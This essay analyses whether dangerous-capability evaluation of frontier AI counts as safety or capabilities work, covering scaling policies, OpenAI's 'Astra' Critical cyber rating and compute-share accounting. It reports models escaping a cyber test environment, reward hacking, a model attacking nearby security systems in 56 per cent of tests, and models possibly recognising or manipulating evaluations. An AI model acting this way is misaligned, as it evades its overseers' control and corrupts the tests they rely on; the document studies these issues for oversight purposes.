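Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10 depends on some time coming back, though it doesn't follow from this sum, since a net loss of exactly zero would make any ratio meaningless. Suppose, for example, that r is 0.4 and v is 2, so that each day of acceleration loses 0.2 days, and the benefit is 5 to 10 times as much, or 1 to 2 days. If no time comes back, the loss rises to a full day and the ratio falls to between 1 and 2. Sharing would still be worthwhile, but with little margin for error in a guess that Christiano himself called wild.

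### His premises since 2023

Investment in agents is no longer small, as the developers' own training and coding products show. Christiano wrote that acceleration gives back more time in areas with little investment, and less than none in heavily funded areas. By his rule, a day of acceleration through general agent design gives back less time today than it did in 2023.

Heavy investment also reduces how much an evaluation team can accelerate coding agents. Each day of acceleration now does more harm, but a typical team causes far less acceleration than before, so the total harm from this work has probably fallen.

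Christiano also argued that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because people can read and judge each step an agent takes. He thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score by cheating. That forecast has held up poorly. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train whole agents on long tasks, which is much closer to the opaque optimisation he contrasted agents with, and the models behind the Hugging Face break-in were cheating on a test. People can still read much of what an agent does, so part of the argument holds, but it no longer supports treating faster progress on agents as having almost no downside.

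His expectation that later days would be worth more has held up better. Governments, companies and researchers have responded as AI has become more capable, for instance with SB 53 and the pacing proposals, and few people were doing any of this in 2023. But a labeller in late 2026 has to compare today with a later day, and if AI is already speeding up AI research, the valuable period may have arrived. Then v, the worth of a later day, would be closer to 1, and the half day given back would no longer make up for the loss.

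Christiano thought the people pushing AI forward would learn least from public evaluations, because they already know their models well. OpenAI's purchase of FrontierMath is some evidence against this, since a developer paid for a better measurement. But OpenAI bought the problems themselves, and a published score would have been worth much less to it. Policymakers lack this inside knowledge of the models, so Christiano's claim that publication informs them most still seems right.

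His argument is narrower than its conclusion suggests. He was writing mainly about the risk that AI systems take over and the general abilities of agents. A method for getting a model to troubleshoot work with a pathogen would easily pass his test because it would do little to speed up AI progress, but Shevlane and colleagues would still want evaluators to keep it private.

### Missing abilities or amplifying them

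Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, argued in 2025 that evaluators such as METR either spread false confidence or compete in public to make AI systems more capable.

Alfour started from the same observation as Christiano, that models have abilities nobody has yet drawn out, but came to nearly the opposite view. He said companies move on to the next model long before they understand the current one. Rules that require a developer to stop at some level of danger assume that tests can detect when a model reaches it, but a model that has just reached that level in a test may really be far past it. He accepted that studying the problem directly would advance capabilities, since techniques that improve weak models would probably work on stronger ones.

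The Naptime case shows both sides of the dilemma. Meta's benchmark made models look nearly harmless, and Glazunov and Brand corrected it by publishing a method that made models better at hacking. They may still have underestimated the models when they wrote in June 2024 that such tools needed substantial progress before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Big Sleep's discovery of a vulnerability in SQLite became public less than five months later.

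Small samples make the false confidence worse. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi test the claim that a model lacks an ability by checking whether its number of successes in independent trials rules out a success rate above some safety threshold. If a model fails all n trials, evaluators can rule out a success rate of p with 95 per cent confidence only when (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05. Thirty failures therefore rule out rates above about 10 per cent, while ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes 299 failures. Even 299 failures don't show how the model would perform with a better scaffold.

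But evaluators have an option between Alfour's two alternatives. They can run the best public scaffold, which shows what an attacker could do today and gives the public nothing new. In coding, where elaborate scaffolds now add little, this approach would miss little that scaffolding could reveal. It could still miss capabilities that further training would bring out, which is a reason to doubt low scores but hardly supports accusing evaluators of amplification.

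How much this middle course misses depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can repeat the tests whenever a better scaffold appears and tighten its safeguards. Once it has released the weights, it can't withdraw them, and people can use the model with any technique invented over the next several years. Matching today's best public scaffold therefore isn't enough for open weights, and Alfour's dilemma largely remains.

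### Keeping elicitation private

A team could also elicit a model's capabilities as well as it can and publish only the score, which prevents most copying. ARC Evals did something like this in 2023. An outside team adds very little to anyone's capabilities if it keeps its code private and the developer promises in writing not to train on the prompts and tasks that pass through the developer's servers.

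Secrecy limits spillover much less when the evaluators work for the developer. The Frontier Red Team's work could be turned into a product without being published, because the knowledge was already inside the company. The same holds for test tasks that a developer owns. An internal team that publishes nothing may have more spillover than an outside team that publishes everything, if the internal team's colleagues are best placed to use its findings. For internal teams, the relevant barrier is between the evaluation team and the product teams.

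Rivals who read that a model solved 17 of 30 break-in tasks also learn that a model can do this, even if the report leaves out how. Reporting only that the model passed a threshold, as Shevlane and colleagues suggest, gives away less, but it also gives policymakers less of the detail that Christiano wanted them to have.

Private methods are also harder to trust, because other evaluators can't find the flaws in a scaffold they haven't seen. Naptime's higher scores on memory corruption, for example, partly depended on a fault that its creators found by looking closely at the test programs. An outside auditor can examine a private method, as METR did with some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence, but readers then have to trust the auditor. Another compromise is for a team to publish its scaffold once a public one performs as well, so that other evaluators can check the old results and developers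 gain almost nothing.

Some researchers would say this care is unnecessary because developers have already thought of anything an outsider could. Cameron D. rejects that reasoning, citing prospect theory as a new line of thinking that changed economics, but admits to not knowing what people should do about the problem.

The objection weakens Christiano's view that innovations such as step-by-step reasoning would have come along anyway. His examples are ideas simple enough for several people to find within weeks, but others may not so readily find a scaffold that took a specialist team a year. Shevlane and colleagues similarly singled out techniques that needed creativity or long experimentation.

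A published result can speed up a developer even if the idea in it is old. Because research budgets are limited, a company may not fund a technique that several of its employees have thought of. An evaluation report showing that the technique doubles a score could persuade managers to fund it.

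## Checking how results enter scaling decisions

Evaluators write their reports mainly to inform scaling decisions, and the effect test depends heavily on how the reports change those decisions. If good results mainly help a company release its next model sooner, critics have a reason to call the evaluations capabilities work.

### Thresholds and responses

Most leading developers have published a policy that says what they will do when a model becomes dangerous enough. The threshold is usually an ability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and the response is usually a set of safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies. Nine set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company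 to drawing out a model's full capabilities when it runs tests. A company that hasn't made this commitment could run weak tests, get low scores and still comply with its own policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

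Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the change, reaching a tracked level triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before the model reaches the critical level.

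Policies like these now have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which must explain how they set and assess thresholds. A developer whose framework promises a test before release could therefore break the law by skipping the test. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

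### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. A result above a threshold obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards, and by implication to stop if it couldn't. However, Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

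Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, but only recommends security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

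The new policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic gives its view of the overall danger and explains why it is going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already impose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the decision.

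Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still contains two conditional promises to delay "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's fall short. A biology result alone triggers neither promise, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

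Poor measurement was one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now do well on most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that they pose little risk, though these results don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Anthropic added the safeguards in doubtful cases anyway, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

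The revision weakened the link between a bad result and a pause, so the benefit of the evaluation team's work now depends more on how managers, the board and outside readers respond to its reports. But the reports may have become more honest. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

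| Company | Result | Response in its policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model reaches High | Adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Model reaches Critical | Adequate safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Model reaches a tracked level | Assessment and proportionate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Model reaches a critical level | The most rigorous governance and safeguards |
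| Anthropic | Model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Existing protections, or stronger ones |
| Anthropic | Model could automate AI research | Security and monitoring goals and outside review; delay under the two conditions above |

### The argument from scaling decisions

Critics can argue from these policies that evaluation is capabilities work. A result that puts the model below the threshold lets scaling go ahead sooner, and on their view, work that speeds up scaling is capabilities work.

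Evaluation results affect scaling decisions at least some of the time, and defenders of evaluation teams gain little by denying it. If results don't affect decisions, a pass can't speed up development, but a bad result can't prevent harm either, and the work loses its main benefit. A benchmarking group that a company has merely renamed as a safety team is in this position, since none of its results could stop a release.

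Whether a pass speeds up scaling depends on what the company would have done without the test. If it would have gone ahead anyway, the test can only slow it down. For example, a 10 per cent chance that the result leads to a three-month pause gives an expected delay of 0.3 months, or about nine days, plus any time the company spends waiting for the score.

The answer changes if law or company policy bars the release of an untested model. Suppose that without its own evaluation team, a company would have to wait two months for outside evaluators, who would find the same problems. Having the team brings the release forward by two months. The possible three-month pause doesn't affect this comparison, because the outside evaluators' findings would have led to it too.

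OpenAI has proposed something similar for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. If that became a rule, evaluators would supply part of the evidence that lets each run continue, and the second premise would routinely hold.

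But evaluators are also partly responsible for the rules. METR introduced the idea of company safety policies in 2023. Without such groups, companies might have had no duty to test, so the comparison would be with a company that scales freely. Someone labelling one team today should take the existing rules as given, but a judgment about whether the whole field has sped up AI development should also count the delays those rules have caused.

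Many companies fall between these cases. Suppose that managers without a test would have a 10 per cent chance of holding the model back for three months out of caution. The expected delay is again 0.3 months, so adding the test does not change the average speed. But managers without a test would delay harmless models about as often as dangerous ones, whereas with a reasonably good test most of the delay would fall on dangerous models, which could reduce the risk a lot.

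The third premise is the weakest, because it would classify financial audits as capabilities work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company needs audited accounts to do that, and it can spend the proceeds on chips. The audit might speed up scaling more than any evaluation, but nobody would describe accountants as making models more capable. The same goes for the recruiters who hire researchers and the electricians who wire data centres.

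Critics could fairly reply that nobody counts accountants as safety staff either. The comparison gives a reason not to classify evaluation as capabilities work merely because it helps a company proceed, but evaluation still has to reduce risk to count as safety work. If a passed evaluation leads to the earlier release of a dangerous model, a labeller applying the effect test should subtract that harm from the evaluation team's benefit, even before considering any effect on investors and rivals.

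### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

The clearest recent case of results affecting a developer's plans involves Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model. Press reports gave different reasons for OpenAI's slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, linked it to the Hugging Face break-in, Axios emphasised Astra's test results, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, cited both. OpenAI's own statements make it possible to partly separate these causes.

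Immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI stated directly that evaluation results had led it to stop some work. Recent evaluations of Astra, along with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, so it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer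 had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

OpenAI has given two accounts of the better-known two-week pause. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The post gave the break-in and the Astra results as joint reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the pause came after the break-in and was meant to make the training infrastructure more secure.

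The dates also suggest that the break-in prompted the pause. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, as the wording of that day's post suggests, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Early results may have influenced the decision to pause, but the company hasn't said so.

An evaluation therefore led OpenAI to pause some work on Astra in August 2026, and that work very probably included training. The 18 August post says that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements while a significant number of workloads remained paused. The evidence that an evaluation score caused the general two-week pause is much weaker. The break-in happened during a cyber evaluation, but the models' conduct caused the alarm, and a labeller shouldn't credit a team with a safety benefit because models escaped from its test.

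Evaluations also helped OpenAI resume its largest training run. While that run was on hold, the company carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August. This supports the critics' second premise, because OpenAI wanted evidence before proceeding and the tests supplied some of it. But the premise is incomplete, because OpenAI might not have paused the run without the earlier results and the break-in.

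The Astra results increased the computing power OpenAI needed as well as causing delay. OpenAI already required monitoring for reinforcement learning and for evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. After 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. An estimate like 0.3 months does not include this kind of effect.

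### Thresholds that led to safeguards

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It still planned to release the model soon. Its policy allows this because a Critical rating requires adequate safeguards, not a permanent stop.

The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, the evaluators built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer.

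OpenAI responded by limiting Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first and training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. Other safeguards might catch the remaining 8.5 per cent, but it was OpenAI that judged the combined protection adequate.

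Anthropic reached a similar outcome in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse for the relevant models. Its policy had led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It continued to develop new models.

A sceptic could say these cases show companies crossing their own thresholds and carrying on, while a defender could say the companies delivered the safeguards their policies promised. To decide, a labeller should check whether the company wrote down its response before it knew the result, and whether outsiders could see that the safeguards worked. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical well before Astra, but it still decided for itself what counted as "adequate".

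The safeguards also need a comparison with what the company would have done anyway. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber protections with each launch since February 2026, so the evaluators can't claim credit for the whole improvement in refusals. They can more plausibly claim credit for the extra monitoring and the restricted access, which OpenAI tied to Astra's abilities.

### AI research as a danger and a goal

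Tests of AI research ability complicate the argument from scaling decisions because they can serve as both a warning and a target. OpenAI's policy tracks self-improvement as a danger, but the company's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes building an automated AI researcher in the first of OpenAI's three main goals.

This undermines the claim that a test can only slow a company that would have scaled anyway. Suppose the results show that a model runs routine experiments reliably but is poor at choosing which ones to run. Managers can immediately give it routine experiments and train its successor to choose better ones. If this makes research 2.5 per cent faster over the next year, the company gains 0.3 months of progress, which cancels the expected delay in the earlier example. Both figures are invented to illustrate how small a speedup can offset the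 delay.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research relies on measuring the company as well as the model. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A model also crosses it if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the difference. The doubled rate must also exceed twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power (which takes better algorithms into account) normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold.

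In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if AI was making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors kept the overall rate of progress constant. An evaluation team could therefore find that AI had greatly accelerated the company's research and still report that the threshold hadn't been crossed.

The tests with the most useful results for a developer are also the ones linked to Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, so it is hard to label them as safety or capabilities work from the policy alone. An auditor would have to find out whether the team sends its detailed results to the people who decide on safeguards, the people who train models, or both. If the team tells research managers only whether the model is above or below the threshold, it keeps most of the safety benefit while giving them much less to train towards.

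### What a pass can prove

A pass means that evaluators using particular methods on a particular date didn't find enough ability to cross a threshold. How much this should reassure a company depends on how likely the model was thought to be dangerous before the test and how often the test misses dangerous models.

Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one. Of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous. The test would flag 14 of them and pass the other 6 along with the 80 harmless ones. A model that passes therefore has a 6 in 86 chance of being dangerous, or about 7 per cent. A pass is useful evidence because it lowers the chance by almost two thirds, but a company that takes it to mean the model is safe has misunderstood the result.

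The misunderstanding can do more harm than having no test. Suppose the company has safeguards that prevent 80 per cent of the harm a dangerous model would do, and that without a test it would use them on every model. The 20 dangerous models would then do as much harm as 4 models without safeguards. With the test, the company puts safeguards on only the 14 flagged models, which do as much harm as 2.8 models without safeguards, and releases the 6 missed ones with none. The total harm equals that of 8.8 models without safeguards, more than twice as much as with no test.

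However, if the company would otherwise have used no safeguards, the same test cuts the harm from 20 to 8.8. The same evaluation can therefore halve the risk or double it, depending on what managers would have done without it. To apply the effect test, a labeller should ask whether a pass leads the company to remove safeguards or only lets it avoid adding more.

Companies can limit false reassurance by treating doubt as a reason to act. OpenAI did this on 7 August, when it strengthened its safeguards because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Anthropic did the same with its biological protections. Such a rule puts evaluators in a difficult position, because the company avoids the expense of stronger safeguards only if the model convincingly passes their tests. This gives the company a reason to prefer evaluators who are easily convinced, so the quality of their elicitation needs independent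 checking.

A pass also goes out of date. Anthropic's early policy set numerical requirements, including spending 1 per cent of computing power on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 it replaced them with a general duty to match the effort of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support confident predictions about the right buffer. Without a reliable buffer, nobody can say how long a pass will stay valid as scaffolds improve and training continues.

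Some dangers lie outside what a test measures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before restoring some access. Better tests of hacking ability wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the problem was that the model took unwanted actions.

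After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra avoids the kind of misconduct OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence about misconduct nobody has seen yet. A model that behaved well because it recognised the tests would also get a perfect score, and Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

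## Choosing a label for a company's report

After considering all of this, a company still has to publish a number. Its report will either give the evaluation team its own row in a table or count it in a larger row, and most readers will never see the evidence behind that choice.

The company could plausibly count the whole team as safety work or as capabilities work, split it by activity, give evaluation its own line, or leave the team out on the ground that testing isn't research.

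A second hypothetical company divides its computing power in the same proportions as the first. In one quarter, it uses 1,000 units for research, including 60 for safety work, and 20 of those 60 go to the evaluation team. The team uses 10 units for elicitation and 10 for running finished tests on new models.

| Option | Safety | Evaluation | Everything else | Total research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
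| All safety | 60 | – | 940 | 1,000 | 6% |
| All capabilities | 40 | – | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Split by activity | 50 | – | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Separate line | 40 | 20 | 940 | 1,000 | 4%, plus 2% for evaluation |
| Left out of research | 40 | – | 940 | 980 | 4.1% |

The company did the same work in every row.

### One label for the whole team

Anyone with an organisation chart can apply the all-safety label, and any two people will get the same answer. The label also matches the team's stated purpose and the subject of nearly all its work.

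A single safety figure hides the 10 units of elicitation, the work most likely to improve the company's products. If the company triples its elicitation next quarter by moving 20 units from product research, the safety share rises from 6 to 8 per cent, even if the extra work mostly produces better general scaffolds.

The all-safety label suits an independent evaluation group, which has no product team that could reuse its scaffolds. It also suits a company whose evaluation team is too small to change the safety share much. If the team used 2 units instead of 20, the safety share would be 6.0 per cent with the team and 5.8 per cent without it, and a footnote would be enough.

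If a company counts the whole team as capabilities work, hardly anyone will dispute that the other 40 units are safety work, because the company has excluded the doubtful ones. That makes the label attractive to a regulator who caps capabilities work and worries about loopholes.

The figure no longer distinguishes a company that tests its models from one that doesn't, which is a bad result for a report meant to show how seriously a company takes the risks. A rival that also spends 40 units on other safety research but has no evaluation team would report the same 4 per cent. The first company could even stop testing, spend the 20 units on its next model and report the same figures as before.

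### Splitting the team or giving it a line

Splitting the team by activity describes what happened most accurately. The test runs count as safety work, the elicitation counts as capabilities work, and the safety share is 5 per cent. An auditor with access to job logs can check the split, so this option works well for enforcing a cap.

Tagging jobs as safety or capabilities works less well when a single run serves both purposes. An evaluator who tries a new scaffold on the development tasks gets a better scaffold and a first idea of the model's ability from the same hours of chip time. If 4 of the 10 elicitation units went on runs like that, the safety share lies between 5.0 and 5.4 per cent. The evaluators who tag the jobs also know which tag looks better, which could bias their choices.

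Government statisticians have the same problem when they try to separate research and development (R&D) from other work at software companies. *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), draft guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of Amazon, which declines to identify R&D separately in its financial reports because it researches, designs, develops and maintains products simultaneously. Amazon told the US financial regulator that any dividing line "would be imprecise". An AI company could say the same about elicitation and testing. The OECD wants companies to keep records that separate the kinds of work, and then to make reasonable and prudent judgements. An evaluation team could follow this advice with little effort by tagging each job when it starts, before anyone knows the quarterly total.

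If a company reports dangerous-capability evaluation and elicitation on a separate line, readers can decide whether to count it as safety work. If that line is 2 per cent of the total and other safety work is 4 per cent, they can put the safety share at 4 or 6 per cent. If the company also splits the line into elicitation and test runs, at 1 per cent each, readers can count only one of them and get 5 per cent.

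Dean and Larsen treat another kind of mixed work this way. Their sample disclosure has a 2 per cent segment for customer traffic that the company later trains on, which both serves customers and improves models. In their summary picture, they add this to the 64 per cent for capabilities research to get 66 per cent, but readers who disagree can undo the addition because the disclosure lists the two figures separately.

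A separate line for evaluation leaves its classification unsettled, and somebody with less information than the company will decide it later. Journalists who want one number for a headline will probably use whichever the company prints first. A regulator who caps only the capabilities line would exempt evaluation by accident, and the company would then report other work as evaluation to keep it out of the cap. Anyone writing a rule that uses the figures therefore has to specify whether evaluation counts as safety or capabilities.

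For a public report, the separate line is still the easiest option to defend. It adds one row, and readers can use it to work out the figures the other options would give, whereas they can't work out the evaluation team's share from a total of 6 per cent.

### Leaving routine testing out of research

The case for leaving the team out altogether comes from national statistics. Statisticians use the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) to decide what counts as R&D. To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

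Routine tests generally don't count as R&D, and the OECD excludes them "even if undertaken by R&D personnel". Blood tests for an ordinary medical check aren't R&D, for example, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is. Keeping daily temperature records isn't R&D, but investigating new ways to measure temperature is.

Running the same fixed set-up on each new model looks like routine testing. Designing the tasks, or working out how to tell a refusal from a lack of ability, looks more like R&D. The OECD makes this distinction for laboratories that check whether products meet standards. Their routine testing isn't R&D, but the time their staff spend devising new or substantially improved test methods is.

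Elicitation can count as R&D or not, depending on whether it is novel. The OECD judges a company's novelty against what its industry already knows, and excludes work that merely copies. A team that builds a scaffold better than the best public one meets this test, unlike a team that only gets the public one running on its own tasks. The R&D label therefore goes to the elicitation most likely to increase models' capabilities.

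If all of the invented company's elicitation is new and all its test runs are routine, removing only the routine runs leaves 50 safety units out of 990, or about 5 per cent. Splitting the team by activity also gave 5 per cent, but by removing the elicitation, which is the other half of the team's work. Two companies could therefore report the same share even though one counts all of its elicitation and none of its testing, while the other does the reverse.

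The boundary is also less firm than the blood test suggests. By convention, the OECD counts the first three phases of clinical trials as R&D. They take place before a drug is approved. Phase 4, which continues the testing afterwards, counts only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance. The draft guidance on software sees some analogies between phase 3 trials and the evaluation of a machine-learning model before deployment. Whether the evaluation is R&D then depends on whether the project's R&D needs it and on what kind of uncertainty it resolves. The first test of whether any model can guide a novice through growing a virus resolves a real scientific uncertainty. The fifth run of that test, on a slightly updated model, resolves much less. (The OECD has since published final guidance under the same title.)

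British tax rules, which the OECD draft summarises, are stricter about software. Testing counts as R&D if its purpose is to feed back into development, but not if it only confirms that the product works. A dangerous-capability test whose results go only to the people who decide on release might well fail this condition, while one whose results help engineers train a better model would pass. A safety label ought to apply more readily to the first test than to the second.

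There is still a good case for excluding routine runs, because they can inflate the safety share without any new research. UK AISI found that in cyber tests, recent models make productive use of far more tokens than they are usually allowed. If the invented company raised its token limits so that its routine runs took 100 units instead of 10, and bought the extra chips, its safety share would rise from 6 per cent to almost 14 (150 units out of 1,090). The tests would be better, but the company would have learned nothing new about making AI safe, and an outsider would read the increase as a change in priorities.

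However, when a company excludes testing from its research figures, it tends to leave testing out of the report altogether. The invented company would report 4.1 per cent and give no sign that it tests anything. The manual was meant to measure how much new knowledge a country produces, not how carefully a company checks its models.

Excluding routine runs suits a national R&D survey or a claim for tax relief, where the company has to follow the official definition anyway. In a safety report, the company can leave these runs out of the research total and list them separately. Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure does this for the classifiers that detect misuse, listing them outside research at 4 per cent.

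### Chips, people and money

Counting people instead of chips changes all of these figures. Suppose the invented company has 1,000 research staff, of whom 100 work on safety, including 40 evaluators. The safety share is 10 per cent with the evaluators and 6 per cent without them.

The high figure for computing power, which includes the evaluators, and the low figure for staff, which excludes them, are both 6 per cent. A reader who sees only "6 per cent of research" can't tell which figure this is.

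The evaluators count for more when effort is measured by headcount than by computing power, because much of their work, such as interviewing virologists, needs few chips. The same is often true of other safety research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the 6 per cent estimate, Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training leading models, so the share doesn't directly show how much effort goes into safety.

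Spending combines computing and staff in one measure. If the invented company spends $3 billion on research computing and $1 billion on research staff, and every unit of computing costs the same and every member of staff costs the same, safety work costs $280 million, or 7 per cent of the $4 billion, when the evaluators are counted. It costs $180 million, or 4.5 per cent, when they are not. Money is the right unit for a target stated as a share of the budget, but the share depends on prices. A fall in the cost of chips would raise the safety share without anyone doing more safety work.

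A newer problem with headcount is that it leaves out AI agents, which now do some of the research. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research computing in the week the 6 per cent figure comes from. If an evaluation team hands its scaffold work to agents and moves three engineers elsewhere, its headcount falls even though it may be doing more elicitation.

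The reported share depends on the total as well as the unit. If research uses half of the invented company's computing power and customers use the rest, 6 per cent of research computing is 3 per cent of all computing, and the company could truthfully report either figure.

### Labels and fixed safety shares

The label matters more when somebody fixes the safety share in advance. OpenAI did so in 2023, when it promised to devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates the loss from such a commitment when nobody yet knows how well safety research works.

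Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent, so safety gets 9 per cent of the computing power used for research. The company takes 18 months to go from automating coding to an AI that outperforms top experts, and there is a 75 per cent chance that people lose control of AI during that time. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats them as assumptions, so the results are consequences of that example, not forecasts.

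A regulator can raise the safety share as long as customers lose no more than a set amount of service and no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. The regulator has to choose constant shares before learning which of 13 versions of the world is real. In some versions, safety research is much less productive than expected. In others, what researchers learn about today's models applies poorly to stronger ones, or the danger continues after the 18 months. For each version, Gan compares the regulator's choice with the best choice it could have made if it had known that version was real.

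In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, committing early raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with deciding with full knowledge. In the other three, each unit of safety computing also counts as 0.2 units of capability research, and the largest increase is about 5 to 8 points.

The extra risk comes mostly from safety research that is not done because the regulator doesn't know that safety work also speeds up capability research. Very little comes from this spillover itself. In one of Gan's cases, the regulator raises safety from 5 to 14.5 per cent of computing power and takes the difference from customers. By Gan's formula, the spillover then makes capability research about 2 per cent faster, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 58.05 to 58.68 per cent. A regulator who had known about the spillover could have made that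 chance 5.44 points lower. Better models reach customers sooner, so customers lose less than the regulator expected, and the regulator could have moved more of their computing power into safety without breaking the limit on their losses.

Gan also finds that, under the same limit on lost service, learning in advance whether safety work has spillover would cut the worst cost from 5.90 points to zero. Learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. This is a reason to tell the regulator how much elicitation there is, but not to move elicitation to the capabilities column.

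The weakest assumption here is that all safety work spills over equally into capabilities. Suppose that in the invented company, each unit of elicitation advances capabilities as much as half a unit of capability research, and the other 50 safety units don't advance them at all. The average spillover is 5 units out of 60, or about 0.08. If a regulator orders the company to double its safety share to 12 per cent and the extra 60 units all go to elicitation, the average rises to 0.29, which is worse than Gan's bad case. If they go to other safety research, it falls to 0.04. The company would report 12 per cent either way, unless it listed elicitation separately.

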